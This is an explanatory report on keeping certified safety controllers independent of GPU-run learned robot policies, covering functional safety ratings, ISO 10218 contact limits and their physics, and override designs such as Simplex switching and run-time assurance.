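# Keeping safety-rated robot controllers independent of GPU-based learned policies

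## A learned policy and a certified controller on one robot

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with control systems people depend on for protection. In industrial robotics, it has long relied on two separate controllers. One moves the robot, and the other, called the certified controller, monitors the motion and stops the robot when the motion crosses a limit. An assessor has checked the certified controller's hardware and software against functional safety standards.

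A robot's motion controller used to run a program that an engineer had written. It now often takes its commands from a learned policy, a trained neural network that turns camera images, joint readings and often a written instruction into motion commands. A large policy built on a model trained on images and text is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Learned policies usually run on a graphics processor (GPU) and have no safety certificate. The usual justification for using them is that the robot's certified safety controller protects people whatever the network computes.

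### From the camera to the motor

In *vla.cpp*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran a compact VLA called SmolVLA on a Universal Robots UR10e arm. The task was to pick up a cup, carry it to a basket and let go. The model was trained for this task on 80 demonstrations.

In each cycle, a client program sends camera images, the instruction and the joint readings to the policy, which in the fastest set-up ran on a laptop's GPU. One part of the network condenses these inputs into numerical features. Another part, the action head, starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands produced by a single inference. The round trip took 111 milliseconds. The client then played out 25 actions at 20 per second before sending new images, so for 1.25 seconds the arm followed commands computed from a scene that might since have changed.

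The gap is shorter in the simulation benchmark *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), where the policy OpenVLA-OFT runs once every eight control steps, or every 400 milliseconds at 20 steps per second. The gap was much longer on a laptop without a usable GPU, where SmolVLA's round trip took 3.65 seconds and the UR10e spent 73 per cent of its time waiting for the next chunk.

The robot's motion controller needs setpoints (commanded positions, velocities or torques) faster than the policy supplies actions. *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026) reports the rates for a UR3, a smaller arm from the same maker. The policy produces 25 actions per second and the robot takes 125 commands per second, so software splits each 40-millisecond action into five evenly spaced sub-steps. Arms from Franka Robotics, common in research laboratories, run at 1,000 cycles per second and need a new command in each cycle, according to *Class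 Robot*, a ROS programming reference page. The motion controller compares each setpoint with the joint's measured position and adjusts the motor current to close the difference.

### Where the certified controller sits

The certified controller operates alongside the chain described so far, which gets the cup into the basket. The *Safety Functions Table* in the manual for Universal Robots' UR15 arm shows the inputs such a controller uses: joint positions, speeds and torques; the tool position and forces calculated from them; and signals from stop buttons and protective devices wired to its safety inputs. The table includes no camera images, instructions or action chunks. The limits the controller enforces on speed, force, position and stopping make up the safety envelope.

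If the arm exceeds a limit, or the controller detects a fault in its own safety-related parts, the controller triggers a stop that ends with the removal of drive power. Many modern drives do this with "safe torque off", a circuit that blocks the switching signals to the transistors feeding the motor. The arrangement is attractive because a motor without current produces no torque, whatever setpoint arrives.

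The force limit shows how the standard and safety controllers divide the work. When the arm presses too hard on something, the standard controller moves it back to its earlier position. Universal Robots does not count that retreat as part of the safety function, because the standard controller performs it. The safety controller allows a fixed time and then initiates a stop. The traditional hardware design also keeps control and safety separate. *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (Texas Instruments, 2022) describes two safety controllers with their own data, clock and power paths, next to an application processor that handles control and communication.

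Robots also have uncertified limits, which readers of research papers can easily mistake for certified ones. In *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026), a team placed a "safety layer" below the policy driving an xArm6. The layer caps the step and speed of each joint and keeps the tool above the table, which is a sensible precaution within the team's own control setup. Franka Robotics builds similar limits into the interface through which outside programs move its arms. According to its *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits*, commands must stay within bounds on position, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and a violation stops the motion. The *Product Manual Franka Research 3* (2025) does not list that check among the robot's rated safety functions.

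The same manual warns that the arm cannot run through this research interface while the certified limits on its speed or position in space are active. A laboratory that streams a learned policy's commands through the interface therefore operates without those limits. It still has an emergency stop, but a person has to press it. Used this way, one of the most popular research arms has only part of the architecture described in this section.

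### Why the policy has no certificate

To certify a control program, an assessor needs a specification of which outputs are correct for which inputs. SmolVLA on the UR10e was instead trained on 80 demonstrations of somebody handling a cup from certain starting positions. The demonstrations do not define the correct output when a hand lies next to the cup, and an assessor cannot trace a requirement to any particular part of the trained network.

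Testing cannot fill the gap. The number of possible colour images of 512 by 512 pixels, the size SmolVLA takes, has almost 1.9 million digits. Testers can only sample, and samples of a practical size give weak assurance. In the simulated trials of Nguyen and colleagues, a policy called BitVLA succeeded in all 100 episodes, yet the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate still extended down to 96.3 per cent. The safety functions of industrial robots typically have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Showing that by testing alone, at the same level of confidence, would take roughly three million hours without a dangerous failure, or some 340 years on one robot. The two scales are so far apart that it hardly helps to distinguish a failed task, such as a dropped cup, from a dangerous failure.

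Engineers test the parts of other large systems and reason about the whole, but this method works poorly for neural networks. In *VLAQuantBench*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reduced the numerical precision of several policies, a common step when a model has to fit into a robot's memory. In a policy called π0.5, reducing precision in two groups of layers separately lowered success on a set of simulated tasks by 1.0 and 5.5 percentage points. Reducing it in both groups at once lowered success by 97.5 points. Extending the reduction from 126 layers to 167 then raised success from 7 to 70.5 per cent, which the separate tests gave no reason to expect. These results come from one crude, uncalibrated way of reducing precision, and calibrating on two episodes removed the severe failures. The results still show that a test result applies only to the exact configuration tested.

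Nguyen and colleagues found that a difference in rounding, in the step that assigns a position to each image patch, changed SmolVLA's output enough to reverse the gripper command. Matching the original rounding raised success on one simulated task from 2 in 10 to 9 in 10. A certificate for the policy would therefore have to cover the network and its runtime software, number format and processor, and an update to any of them could require a new assessment.

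Those components are mostly general-purpose products, such as gaming graphics cards, ordinary operating systems and open-source libraries. Some GPU platforms carry safety claims, but those claims do not cover the commands that a network running on the platform will produce.

*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), a model card that Google DeepMind published on 30 July, describes a vision-language-action (VLA) model that runs on the robot's own hardware. The model takes text, images and joint readings and returns actions as numbers. Google DeepMind lists tasks unlike the training data as a known limitation. It also excludes the risks of mobile robots and whole-body control from its evaluation, which concentrated on standing robots with two arms. For deployment, it recommends several layers: a separate reasoning model to judge whether an action makes sense, low-level controllers for collision-free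 motion, balance and force, and "hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms". Whoever builds the robot has to choose those mechanisms.

### How engineers rate a safety function

A safety function is one protective task with a defined trigger and result, such as stopping when a joint exceeds its speed limit. Ratings apply to individual functions, not to the robot as a whole. On the Franka arm, the monitoring and stopping functions have the same rating, and the function that cuts power to the gripper has a much lower one.

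Two scales express how reliably a function has to work. The performance level (PL), from ISO 13849, runs from a to e. The safety integrity level (SIL), from IEC 61508, runs from 1 to 4, and machinery uses the first three. Both scales refer to the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, abbreviated PFH or PFHd. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to respond to a demand, which is an occasion when it has to act. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily loses production time but counts as safe.

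| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Comparable SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL d, the usual level for industrial robots, allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million. Universal Robots gives each of its safety functions a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or less than one in about 630 years of continuous running. A fleet of a thousand arms working around the clock could still see one or two such failures a year in any given function. PFH values also add up along a safety chain, so if a light curtain triggers the stop, its PFH is added to the robot's.

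A frequency is not enough for a performance level. ISO 13849 also sorts architectures into categories:

- Category B is the basic level, at which a single fault can disable the function.
- Category 1 has the same weakness but uses well-tried components and principles, so that faults are rarer.
- Category 2 adds automatic tests at intervals, which leaves the time between tests exposed.
- In Category 3 no single fault disables the function, although some faults can stay undetected and accumulate.
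- Category 4 keeps working through such an accumulation as well, or detects each fault early enough to prevent it.

Universal Robots and Franka Robotics both state that their main safety functions meet PL d with Category 3. This normally means two channels, each able to stop the arm.

Stop categories are a separate matter, as Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* notes. They come from IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines, and describe how motion ends. Stop category 0 cuts power immediately. Stop category 1 brakes under power and cuts it once the machine is still. Stop category 2 brakes and then holds the machine still with the power on. On Universal Robots' arms, the emergency stop is category 1, a stop triggered by an external protective device is category 2, and exceeding an internal torque limit causes a category 0 stop. On the Franka arm, the normal motor control does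 the braking in category 1 and 2 stops, while a safety function monitors the deceleration.

All the frequencies above describe random hardware failures, in which a component breaks by chance at a rate that an engineer can estimate from data on similar components. Systematic failures come from mistakes in the design, specification, software or configuration, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. For example, a mistyped speed limit is a systematic failure and has no rate per hour. The standards address such mistakes with rules for development, review and validation.

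A policy that reaches for the wrong object fails systematically in this sense. Component data can't be used to predict how often it will do so, and a second copy on a second GPU would tend to make the same error. The two usual remedies, reliable parts and duplicate channels, therefore do little to prevent such errors.

### What each standard governs

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems in any industry, and it covers their whole life, from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning. ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machinery control systems, and IEC 62061 covers much of the same subject in terms of safety integrity levels (SIL).

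ISO 10218 applies these ideas to industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) explains that it covers the robot as partly completed machinery, while Part 2 covers the finished application or cell. Much of a robot arm's danger depends on the tool attached to it later and the task it is given. ISO has therefore dropped the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be shown to be safe for work alongside people. The series assumes a workplace with working adults and no members of the public. Part 1 excludes, among other products, medical robots, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, where many developers of learned policies would like to sell. It has clauses on speed monitoring, stopping, parameter settings and cybersecurity, but none devoted to learned control.

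The 2025 edition loosened the 2011 requirement, which Texas Instruments summarises as PL d with Category 3, or SIL 2 with tolerance of one hardware fault. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article for machine builders, Part 2 now lists safety functions with a default level for each, such as PL d for a protective stop and PL c for the emergency stop. Designers may depart from a default if they do a fuller risk assessment. Robots too weak to do serious harm form a separate class, usually at PL b.

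In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview from a year before the standard was published, two specialists at the controller manufacturer expected that Category 3 would no longer be required where the dangerous failure rate stays below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. They wondered whether this would lead to single-channel safety controllers. If so, "PL d" on a data sheet would no longer mean that the controller has a second channel.

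The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), published on 7 September, added the European versions of both parts of the new edition to the list of harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive. A manufacturer who follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The list lapses on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the directive.

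### The argument in six premises

The argument for putting an uncertified policy on a robot is that the certified controller protects people whatever the policy commands. The controller keeps the robot inside the safety envelope or stops it, and in either case the robot does not injure anyone.

A PL d rating supports one step of this reasoning, the claim that the certified controller will rarely fail undetected. The conclusion requires considerably more, and any one of the six premises below can be false even if the other five are true.

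1. The limits suffice. A robot that respects every limit on speed, force and position must be unable to cause serious harm, including with the tool and the object it happens to be holding.
2. The failures are independent. Whatever makes the policy or its computer misbehave, a surge on a shared power supply for example, must not disable the certified controller as well.
3. The measurements are right. If someone has entered the wrong tool length, the controller will calculate the wrong tool speed and enforce its limit on that.
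4. The reaction is in time. Detection, signalling and braking all take time, and the arm keeps moving until they are over.
5. The response is safe from every state that the policy can reach. Franka Robotics warns that a gripper can drop its object when the power goes, and that the arm sinks a few centimetres before its locking bolts hold it.
6. Nothing the AI computes can loosen the limits. Many robots switch between stricter and more generous settings on an external signal, and the premise fails if that signal comes from a neural network's judgement that nobody is near.

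## What the certified limits on speed, force and workspace prevent

The first premise is that a robot inside its safety envelope cannot seriously harm anyone. Whether this is true depends on which quantities the certified controller limits, the values entered for those limits, and what the gripper is holding. The controller has hardly any information about what the gripper is holding.

### The limits on a current arm

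Universal Robots lists 23 safety functions in the manual for its UR20 arm. About half limit the arm's motion or force, and the others handle stop buttons, enabling switches and signals to neighbouring machines. Two channels normally check each limit.

| Limit | What the controller checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | Angle of each joint | The arm slows or stops |
| Joint speed | Speed of each joint | The arm slows or stops |
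| Joint torque | Torque in each joint, against a fixed factory value | Power goes off at once (stop category 0) |
| Safety planes and tool orientation | Position of the tool, flange and elbow; direction of the tool | The arm slows, reduces torque or stops |
| Tool and elbow speed | Speed of these two points | The arm stops |
| Force | Joint torques that correspond to the permitted force at the tool and elbow | Torque stays capped; the arm stops after a fixed time |
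| Momentum | Momentum of the whole arm | The arm stops |
| Power | Torque times speed, added up over all joints | Torque falls while speed stays the same |
| Stopping time and distance | Time and distance the arm would need to stop from its present motion | The arm slows or stops |
| Wrist clamping torque | Torque in the three wrist joints | The arm stops |

Speed checks at the tool and the elbow also cover the part of the arm between them, because no point there can move faster than the faster end. The position limits allow for braking. According to Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions*, from the manual for the smaller UR3e, the arm slows down before it reaches a safety plane or joint limit so that it can stop in time.

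The same page states that positions and speeds are relative to the robot's base. If the arm stands on a cart moving at 1 metre per second, a tool limited to 0.25 metres per second can still collide with something at 1.25 metres per second. According to *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 now requires manufacturers to explain how to apply the robot's speed limit when an additional axis moves the whole base.

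Most limits also have a tolerance. On the UR20, it is 50 millimetres per second for tool speed, 25 newtons for force and 40 millimetres for a safety plane. These tolerances are small compared with the arm's full capability, but they matter when a limit has to be very low.

Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* defines the tool force limit as the maximum force in clamping situations, where the arm presses on something that cannot move away. In a collision, force can peak before a stop takes effect. The peak depends mainly on speed and mass, so a force limit needs to be combined with a speed limit. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also calls for position monitoring, so that different work areas can have different limits.

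Users can switch off the wrist clamping limit, one of the protections in the table. Universal Robots warns in the UR15 manual that the three wrist joints may then exceed the force limit.

### Default levels and robot classes

Nelson Shea, who works for Universal Robots and chaired the ISO working group on robot safety, counts more than 20 required safety functions in the new Part 1, compared with a few in 2011. Part 2 sets PL d as the default level for the enabling switch, reduced speed and the protective stop, according to the extract published by IBF Solutions.

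The emergency stop has a lower default, PL c, because a designer cannot use it as the main protection when somebody has to notice the danger and press the button. A light curtain or scanner triggers a protective stop automatically. The mandatory reduced-speed function keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres per second.

Part 1 also divides robots into two classes. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, give the three conditions for Class I:

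- The moving parts weigh no more than 10 kilograms.
- The tool cannot exceed 250 millimetres per second.
- The arm cannot exert more than 50 newtons.

All other industrial robots belong to Class II. The class depends on the arm's physical capability, so a fast arm that software holds to 250 millimetres per second remains in Class II, because the limit is lost if the software fails. Class I requires PL b, which a single channel without monitoring can reach. The 50-newton figure is below the force at which pain began for every body part in the study behind the standard. The classification covers only the bare arm, though, so a Class I robot can still hold a dangerous tool such as a scalpel.

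Ferraro and colleagues also confirm that PL d no longer implies a second channel, as KEBA's specialists expected before publication. A Class II function can reach PL d with a Category 2 architecture if its rate of dangerous failures is low enough.

### From a pain threshold to a permitted speed

The standard's contact limits come largely from a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a small metal surface against 100 healthy adults at 29 places on the body and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. ISO published limits based on this work in ISO/TS 15066 in 2016. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 adopts them unchanged.

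The standard distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot traps a body part against something solid, such as a table, and keeps pressing. In transient contact, it strikes a body part that is free to move away. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, so the transient limits are twice as high, except for the face, forehead and skull, where the two limits are the same.

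To convert a force limit into a speed limit, the standard models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot, with effective mass M, hits a body part of mass m at speed v. The body part is initially at rest, and its tissue acts as a spring of stiffness k.

The spring compresses until both masses move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so this common speed is Mv / (M + m). The masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot brought with it, and the spring holds the difference:

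½Mv² − ½(M + m) × [Mv / (M + m)]² = ½μv², where μ = Mm / (M + m)

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass. A spring that pushes back with force F stores the energy F² / 2k. If F is the highest permitted force, the highest permitted speed follows:

½μv² = F² / 2k, and therefore v = F / √(μk)

The force peaks at the moment of greatest compression, so it makes no difference to the result whether the two bodies then bounce apart.

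ISO/TS 15066 calculates the robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) puts the moving mass of a UR10e at about 30 kilograms, which gives an effective mass of about 15 kilograms for an empty arm. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the standard's values for the human body.

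For a hand that is free to move, μ = 15 × 0.6 / 15.6 = 0.577 kilograms. The permitted speed is 280 / √(0.577 × 75,000), or 1.35 metres per second. For the chest, μ is 10.9 kilograms and the speed is 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or 0.54 metres per second. A clamped body part cannot recoil, so it behaves like an infinitely heavy one. In that case μ equals the robot's full 15 kilograms, and the lower force limit applies.

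| Body part | Force limit, clamped / free | Stiffness | Effective mass | Permitted speed, clamped | Permitted speed, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 / 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.13 m/s | 1.35 m/s |
| Chest | 140 / 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.23 m/s | 0.54 m/s |
| Face | 65 / 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.06 m/s | 0.13 m/s |

A free hand can take a faster blow than the chest because it is light and gives way. When both are clamped, the chest can take the faster blow because it is softer. The permitted speed for a clamped hand is a tenth of that for a free one. A load lowers the limits further. With the UR10e's maximum of 12.5 kilograms in the gripper, the limit for a clamped hand falls to about 0.10 metres per second. The general reduced-speed ceiling of 0.25 metres per second is therefore too high for a clamped hand or face.

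The certified controller cannot detect from its inputs whether a hand is between the gripper and the table. Without a reliable way to track people, an engineer has to assume the worst case. If a face could be trapped, an empty UR10e may move at only 6 centimetres per second. At that speed, moving a cup 60 centimetres takes about ten seconds. Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 10 centimetres per second for the lighter Franka arm. Such low limits create a strong commercial incentive to argue that trapping cannot happen.

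The standard is less strict about clamping than the table above. Zanella and colleagues point out that the standard lowers the force limit for a clamped body part but keeps that part's own mass in the formula, as if it could still recoil. This gives a speed limit of 0.67 metres per second for a clamped hand. If the hand cannot move, the model predicts a force of roughly 710 newtons at that speed, five times the force limit.

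The definitions are also ambiguous. Kirschner and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment*, found that the specification defines transient contact partly by whether the body part can recoil and partly by how long the contact lasts. They quote guidance from the TÜV Austria Group under which any contact counts as transient if the person can withdraw within half a second. So two competent assessors could set different force limits for the same pinched hand, one at 140 newtons and the other at 280.

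### Measured forces and factory settings

Svarny and colleagues compared the formula with 2,250 measured collisions between three robots and a device that imitates the back of a hand. For a trapped hand and a UR10e carrying no load, the formula gives 0.26 metres per second as the speed that keeps the force below 280 newtons in the first half-second. With the least restrictive factory settings and no padding, the arm stayed within that limit at 0.3 metres per second in one place but exceeded it in another even at 0.2, the lowest speed tested. The sustained force was never the limiting factor in these unpadded tests, because the UR10e bounced back.

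In tests with a much heavier industrial robot, a KUKA Cybertech of about 255 kilograms, the force depended heavily on clamping. It stayed below 280 newtons at every speed up to 0.6 metres per second when the device could slide away, even without padding. With the device fixed in place, the force at one location exceeded 500 newtons at speeds above 0.3 metres per second, although the robot had a pressure-sensitive skin that triggered a stop on contact.

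Svarny and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure forces on site. This is manageable for a programmed robot because its path is known, so an engineer can test the points where the robot could trap a hand. Under a learned policy, the arm may approach the table from a different direction each time. The engineer must then find the worst point in the whole permitted workspace, or use safety planes to shrink the workspace until it can be tested.

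The values that come with a robot cannot replace this work. The table below compares two presets of the UR10e with the default settings in Hyundai Robotics' *Robot limiting parameters*.

| Limit | UR10e, second most restrictive preset | UR10e, least restrictive preset | Hyundai default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool speed | 0.75 m/s | 5.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Tool force | 120 N | 250 N | 150 N |
| Power | 200 W | 1,000 W | 350 W |
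| Momentum | 10 kg·m/s | 100 kg·m/s | 50 kg·m/s |

A sustained force of 250 newtons exceeds the standard's clamping limit for every region of the body. The highest limit is 220 newtons, for thighs and knees. Hyundai's default exceeds the limits for the hand and the chest, and even the 120 newtons of the stricter UR10e preset is above the limits for the abdomen and the face. All three tool speeds are several times too high for a clamped hand. The momentum limit on the Hyundai robots doesn't account for the payload.

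The company that builds the application has to replace these starting values after a risk assessment. If it does not, the safety function will enforce a limit that permits injury, even though its reliability meets PL d.

The limits leave some margin before injury because they mark the onset of pain, which normally comes first. A robot that slightly exceeds them will therefore not necessarily hurt anyone badly. Nobody knows how wide the margin is, because most injury data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which show little about bruises and other mild damage. For blunt contact with a healthy adult, properly chosen limits still support the first premise well. However, the volunteers in Mainz included no children, and the collision model does not cover strain from prolonged contact, such as when a person and a robot carry something together.

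### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Robert Gruendel, formerly the principal robotic safety engineer at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, says he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*), which would take forces far above these limits. He sued the company for wrongful termination in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (Newsio, 2025) reports that, according to his lawyers, the company dismissed him in September, days after his most direct and best documented complaints.

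The suit alleges that internal impact tests on the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull, Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports. It also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure cancelled work on certifying the emergency stop at the request of engineering managers. The source for the emergency stop allegation is weak: a chatbot's summary of the complaint in the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As.

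Figure told CNBC that it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims were false, according to the reply quoted in Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*.

Even if Gruendel describes the measurements accurately, a peak force is hard to interpret without knowing the robot's speed, the contact area and whether the target could recoil. Such tests still matter because a humanoid for the home falls outside ISO 10218, so that standard's contact limits do not automatically bind its maker.

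### Hazards outside the limits

The calculations so far assume a blunt surface, but a sharp object concentrates the same force on a much smaller area. A robot pressing with 120 newtons through a tip of one square millimetre exerts a pressure of 12,000 newtons per square centimetre. In the test for Class I robots, 100 newtons per square centimetre counts as safely below the onset of pain.

A lower force limit cannot solve this problem. The tip would have to press with no more than 1 newton to stay within 100 newtons per square centimetre. The UR20's force limit has a tolerance of 25 newtons, and the lowest limit that Hyundai's menu accepts is 50 newtons. A designer can instead cover the blade, round the edges or build a gripper that cannot pick up a knife. If the task needs an exposed blade, people have to stay behind a guard or out of reach.

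The standard lists a value for the face but none for the eye. A workspace limit helps protect the eyes because a safety plane can keep the tool below the head height of anyone standing or sitting at the table, although it does not protect somebody who bends down to look at the work. A pointed tool near face height needs a shield or a fence.

A robot handling hot liquid can injure someone without touching them. A policy could tip a cup of boiling water over a person's arm without exceeding any speed or force limit. An engineer can partly protect against this by setting the tool-orientation limit so that the gripper must stay nearly upright. This setting allows carrying but rules out pouring, and the water can still spill if the arm jerks. A lid or cooler water protects people in both cases.

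The limits also do not prevent the robot from dropping objects. The policy normally commands the gripper as well as the arm, and opening the gripper does not break any limit on the arm's speed or force. An object that falls one metre lands at 4.4 metres per second, however slowly the arm was moving. A speed limit helps more against throwing, because a thrown object starts at about the gripper's speed at release. An engineer can guard against drops by choosing a gripper that locks mechanically and using safety planes to keep loads away from where people stand or put their feet.

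Powered tools need their own stop. On the UR20, a protective stop halts the arm but leaves the electrical signals at the tool unchanged. This helps a gripper keep its hold, but a grinder or heat gun connected there may keep running. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses for the shape and surfaces of tools, their protective devices, hazardous substances, temperature and the stopping of connected equipment. The standard thus covers most of these hazards, but whoever designs the application is responsible for addressing them, and few of the remedies are settings in the arm's certified controller.

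The hardest case is a correct motion at the wrong moment. Suppose a policy has learned to put a cup in a basket and does it perfectly while someone is reaching into the basket. The joint angles and speeds don't distinguish this from any other successful attempt. If the limits are set for a clamped hand, the person may feel a painful pinch at worst. But if the robot presses another machine's start button while someone has an arm inside that machine, the robot's own limits don't protect them.

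Lower limits reduce the harm only in the first situation. To prevent the second, the other machine needs its own guard or interlock so that it cannot start while anyone can reach the danger. A scanner or light curtain can also stop the robot when a person approaches, if the device is placed far enough from the robot for the arm to stop in time.

For a conventional robot, an engineer can go through these hazards one by one. Nelson Shea explains that a robot application includes the tool, the intended use, the task program and the workpieces, which are all normally known in advance. A policy that follows written or spoken instructions may pick up anything within reach, including scissors left on the table. The risk assessment then has to cover every object that could plausibly be there, or the operator has to control what enters the workspace.

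## Stopping, switching and correcting: three ways to override a policy

Limits on speed, force and position protect people only if something overrides the policy in time. Designers override policies in three main ways. A monitor compares the robot's motion with the limits and stops the robot if it exceeds one. A switching system transfers control from the policy to a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. A safety filter leaves the policy in control and changes each command only as much as needed to satisfy a stated constraint.

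Suppose a policy drives a gripper at an angle towards a safety plane. A monitor stops the arm. A backup controller might move the arm back to a rest position. A filter slows the approach but lets the gripper keep moving parallel to the plane, so the task may still succeed. Preserving more of the task requires knowing more about the robot and its surroundings.

| Method | What it has to know | What an assessor can realistically certify |
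|---|---|---|
| Monitor and stop | The robot's own position, speed and force, and how far it travels while braking | The whole function, as on current industrial arms |
| Switch to a backup controller | The robot's own state, and how the robot moves under the backup controller | The backup controller and the switching rule, if both are simple |
| Safety filter | The robot's own state and response to commands and, to avoid collisions, the shape and position of everything nearby | The calculation and any fixed limits, but hardly a map of obstacles built from camera images |

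Stopping works where standing still is safe. That is usually true of an arm bolted to a table, but a humanoid stopped in mid-stride would fall over.

### Lui Sha's Simplex architecture

The best-known switching design came from factory automation. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a design for replacing control software while the plant keeps running. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of the same program on several computers and take a majority vote, which doesn't protect against a mistake in the program itself. Voting also makes upgrades difficult, because if engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old ones outvote them, and if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version can bring the system down.

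Their alternative was to run controllers of different design that meet the same basic requirements. They compare this to an airliner's oxygen masks, which are a poor substitute for a pressurised cabin but keep the passengers alive. The design, called Simplex, has three parts:

- a complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has been able to verify;
- a simple controller, which performs less well but which engineers have verified;
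- decision logic, which chooses the controller whose commands reach the machine.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. They invited audience members to put bugs into the complex controller while it was running, and the pole stayed up.

Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. In a later position paper, *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting example. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list, without adding or changing any items, and then run a quick check that the result is in order.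 If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is correct however badly the fast program behaves.

A robot's commands don't allow such a check, because no quick test shows whether a given wrist movement is the right next step in picking up a cup. Sha's decision logic may execute a command without knowing whether it is correct, as long as the simple controller can still recover from the resulting state. It rejects any command that might lead to a state from which the simple controller can't recover.

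The architecture suits learned policies mainly because its safety argument does not depend on how the complex controller works internally, so it applies equally to a neural network, a buggy program or a human. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. The patient is a controller that cannot be verified, and the pump must be safe regardless. Another is the Boeing 777, whose modern flight control software is meant to keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the 747's, can handle.

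The argument holds only if faults in the complex part do not corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and the simple part works despite every fault the designers have assumed. The first two conditions resemble the second and fourth premises of the argument for certified controllers, which concern independence and timely reaction.

### Which states are recoverable

A state is recoverable if the backup response can still keep the robot within every limit from that state. For an arm that only has to stop before a safety plane, this condition can be written in one line.

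The gripper moves straight towards the plane at speed v and is still a distance d away. The brakes take effect after a delay τ, during which the gripper travels vτ. It then slows down at a constant rate a. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the gripper travels another v²/(2a). The state is recoverable only if

d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a)

The recoverable set is every combination of distance and speed that satisfies this inequality. At 1 metre per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the gripper travels 10 centimetres during the delay and another 10 while braking, so it must start to react at least 20 centimetres from the plane. At 2 metres per second, this distance triples to 60 centimetres.

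If the decision logic switches late, when the gripper is 15 centimetres from the plane, the delay uses up 10 centimetres and leaves 5 for a braking manoeuvre that needs 10. The gripper crosses the plane at 0.71 metres per second and stops 5 centimetres beyond it. If the switch comes at 10 centimetres, the gripper crosses at full speed. In both cases, the backup controller worked correctly and took over while the gripper was still on the permitted side.

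The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between states that obey the safety limits now and states from which the system can keep obeying them. A car heading for a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is only in the first group, because it has not hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid it. The stopping-distance limit on Universal Robots' arms applies the same reasoning.

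The inequality assumes constant speed during the delay, but the policy may be accelerating the gripper. If the gripper accelerates at 5 metres per second squared for the 0.1 seconds, it reaches 1.5 metres per second and needs 35 centimetres in total to stop. The decision logic must therefore test the state a command would lead to, assuming the worst acceleration the policy could command before the brakes act.

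A larger margin is safer but causes more unnecessary interventions. The US Air Force had to make this trade-off for a system that keeps F-16 fighters from hitting the ground, where the pilot takes the place of the unverified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

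Hobbs and colleagues report that the automatic recovery system's designers asked test pilots to fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began within the last 1.5 seconds before it was too late to pull up. One pilot expected a single false recovery would make pilots turn the system off.

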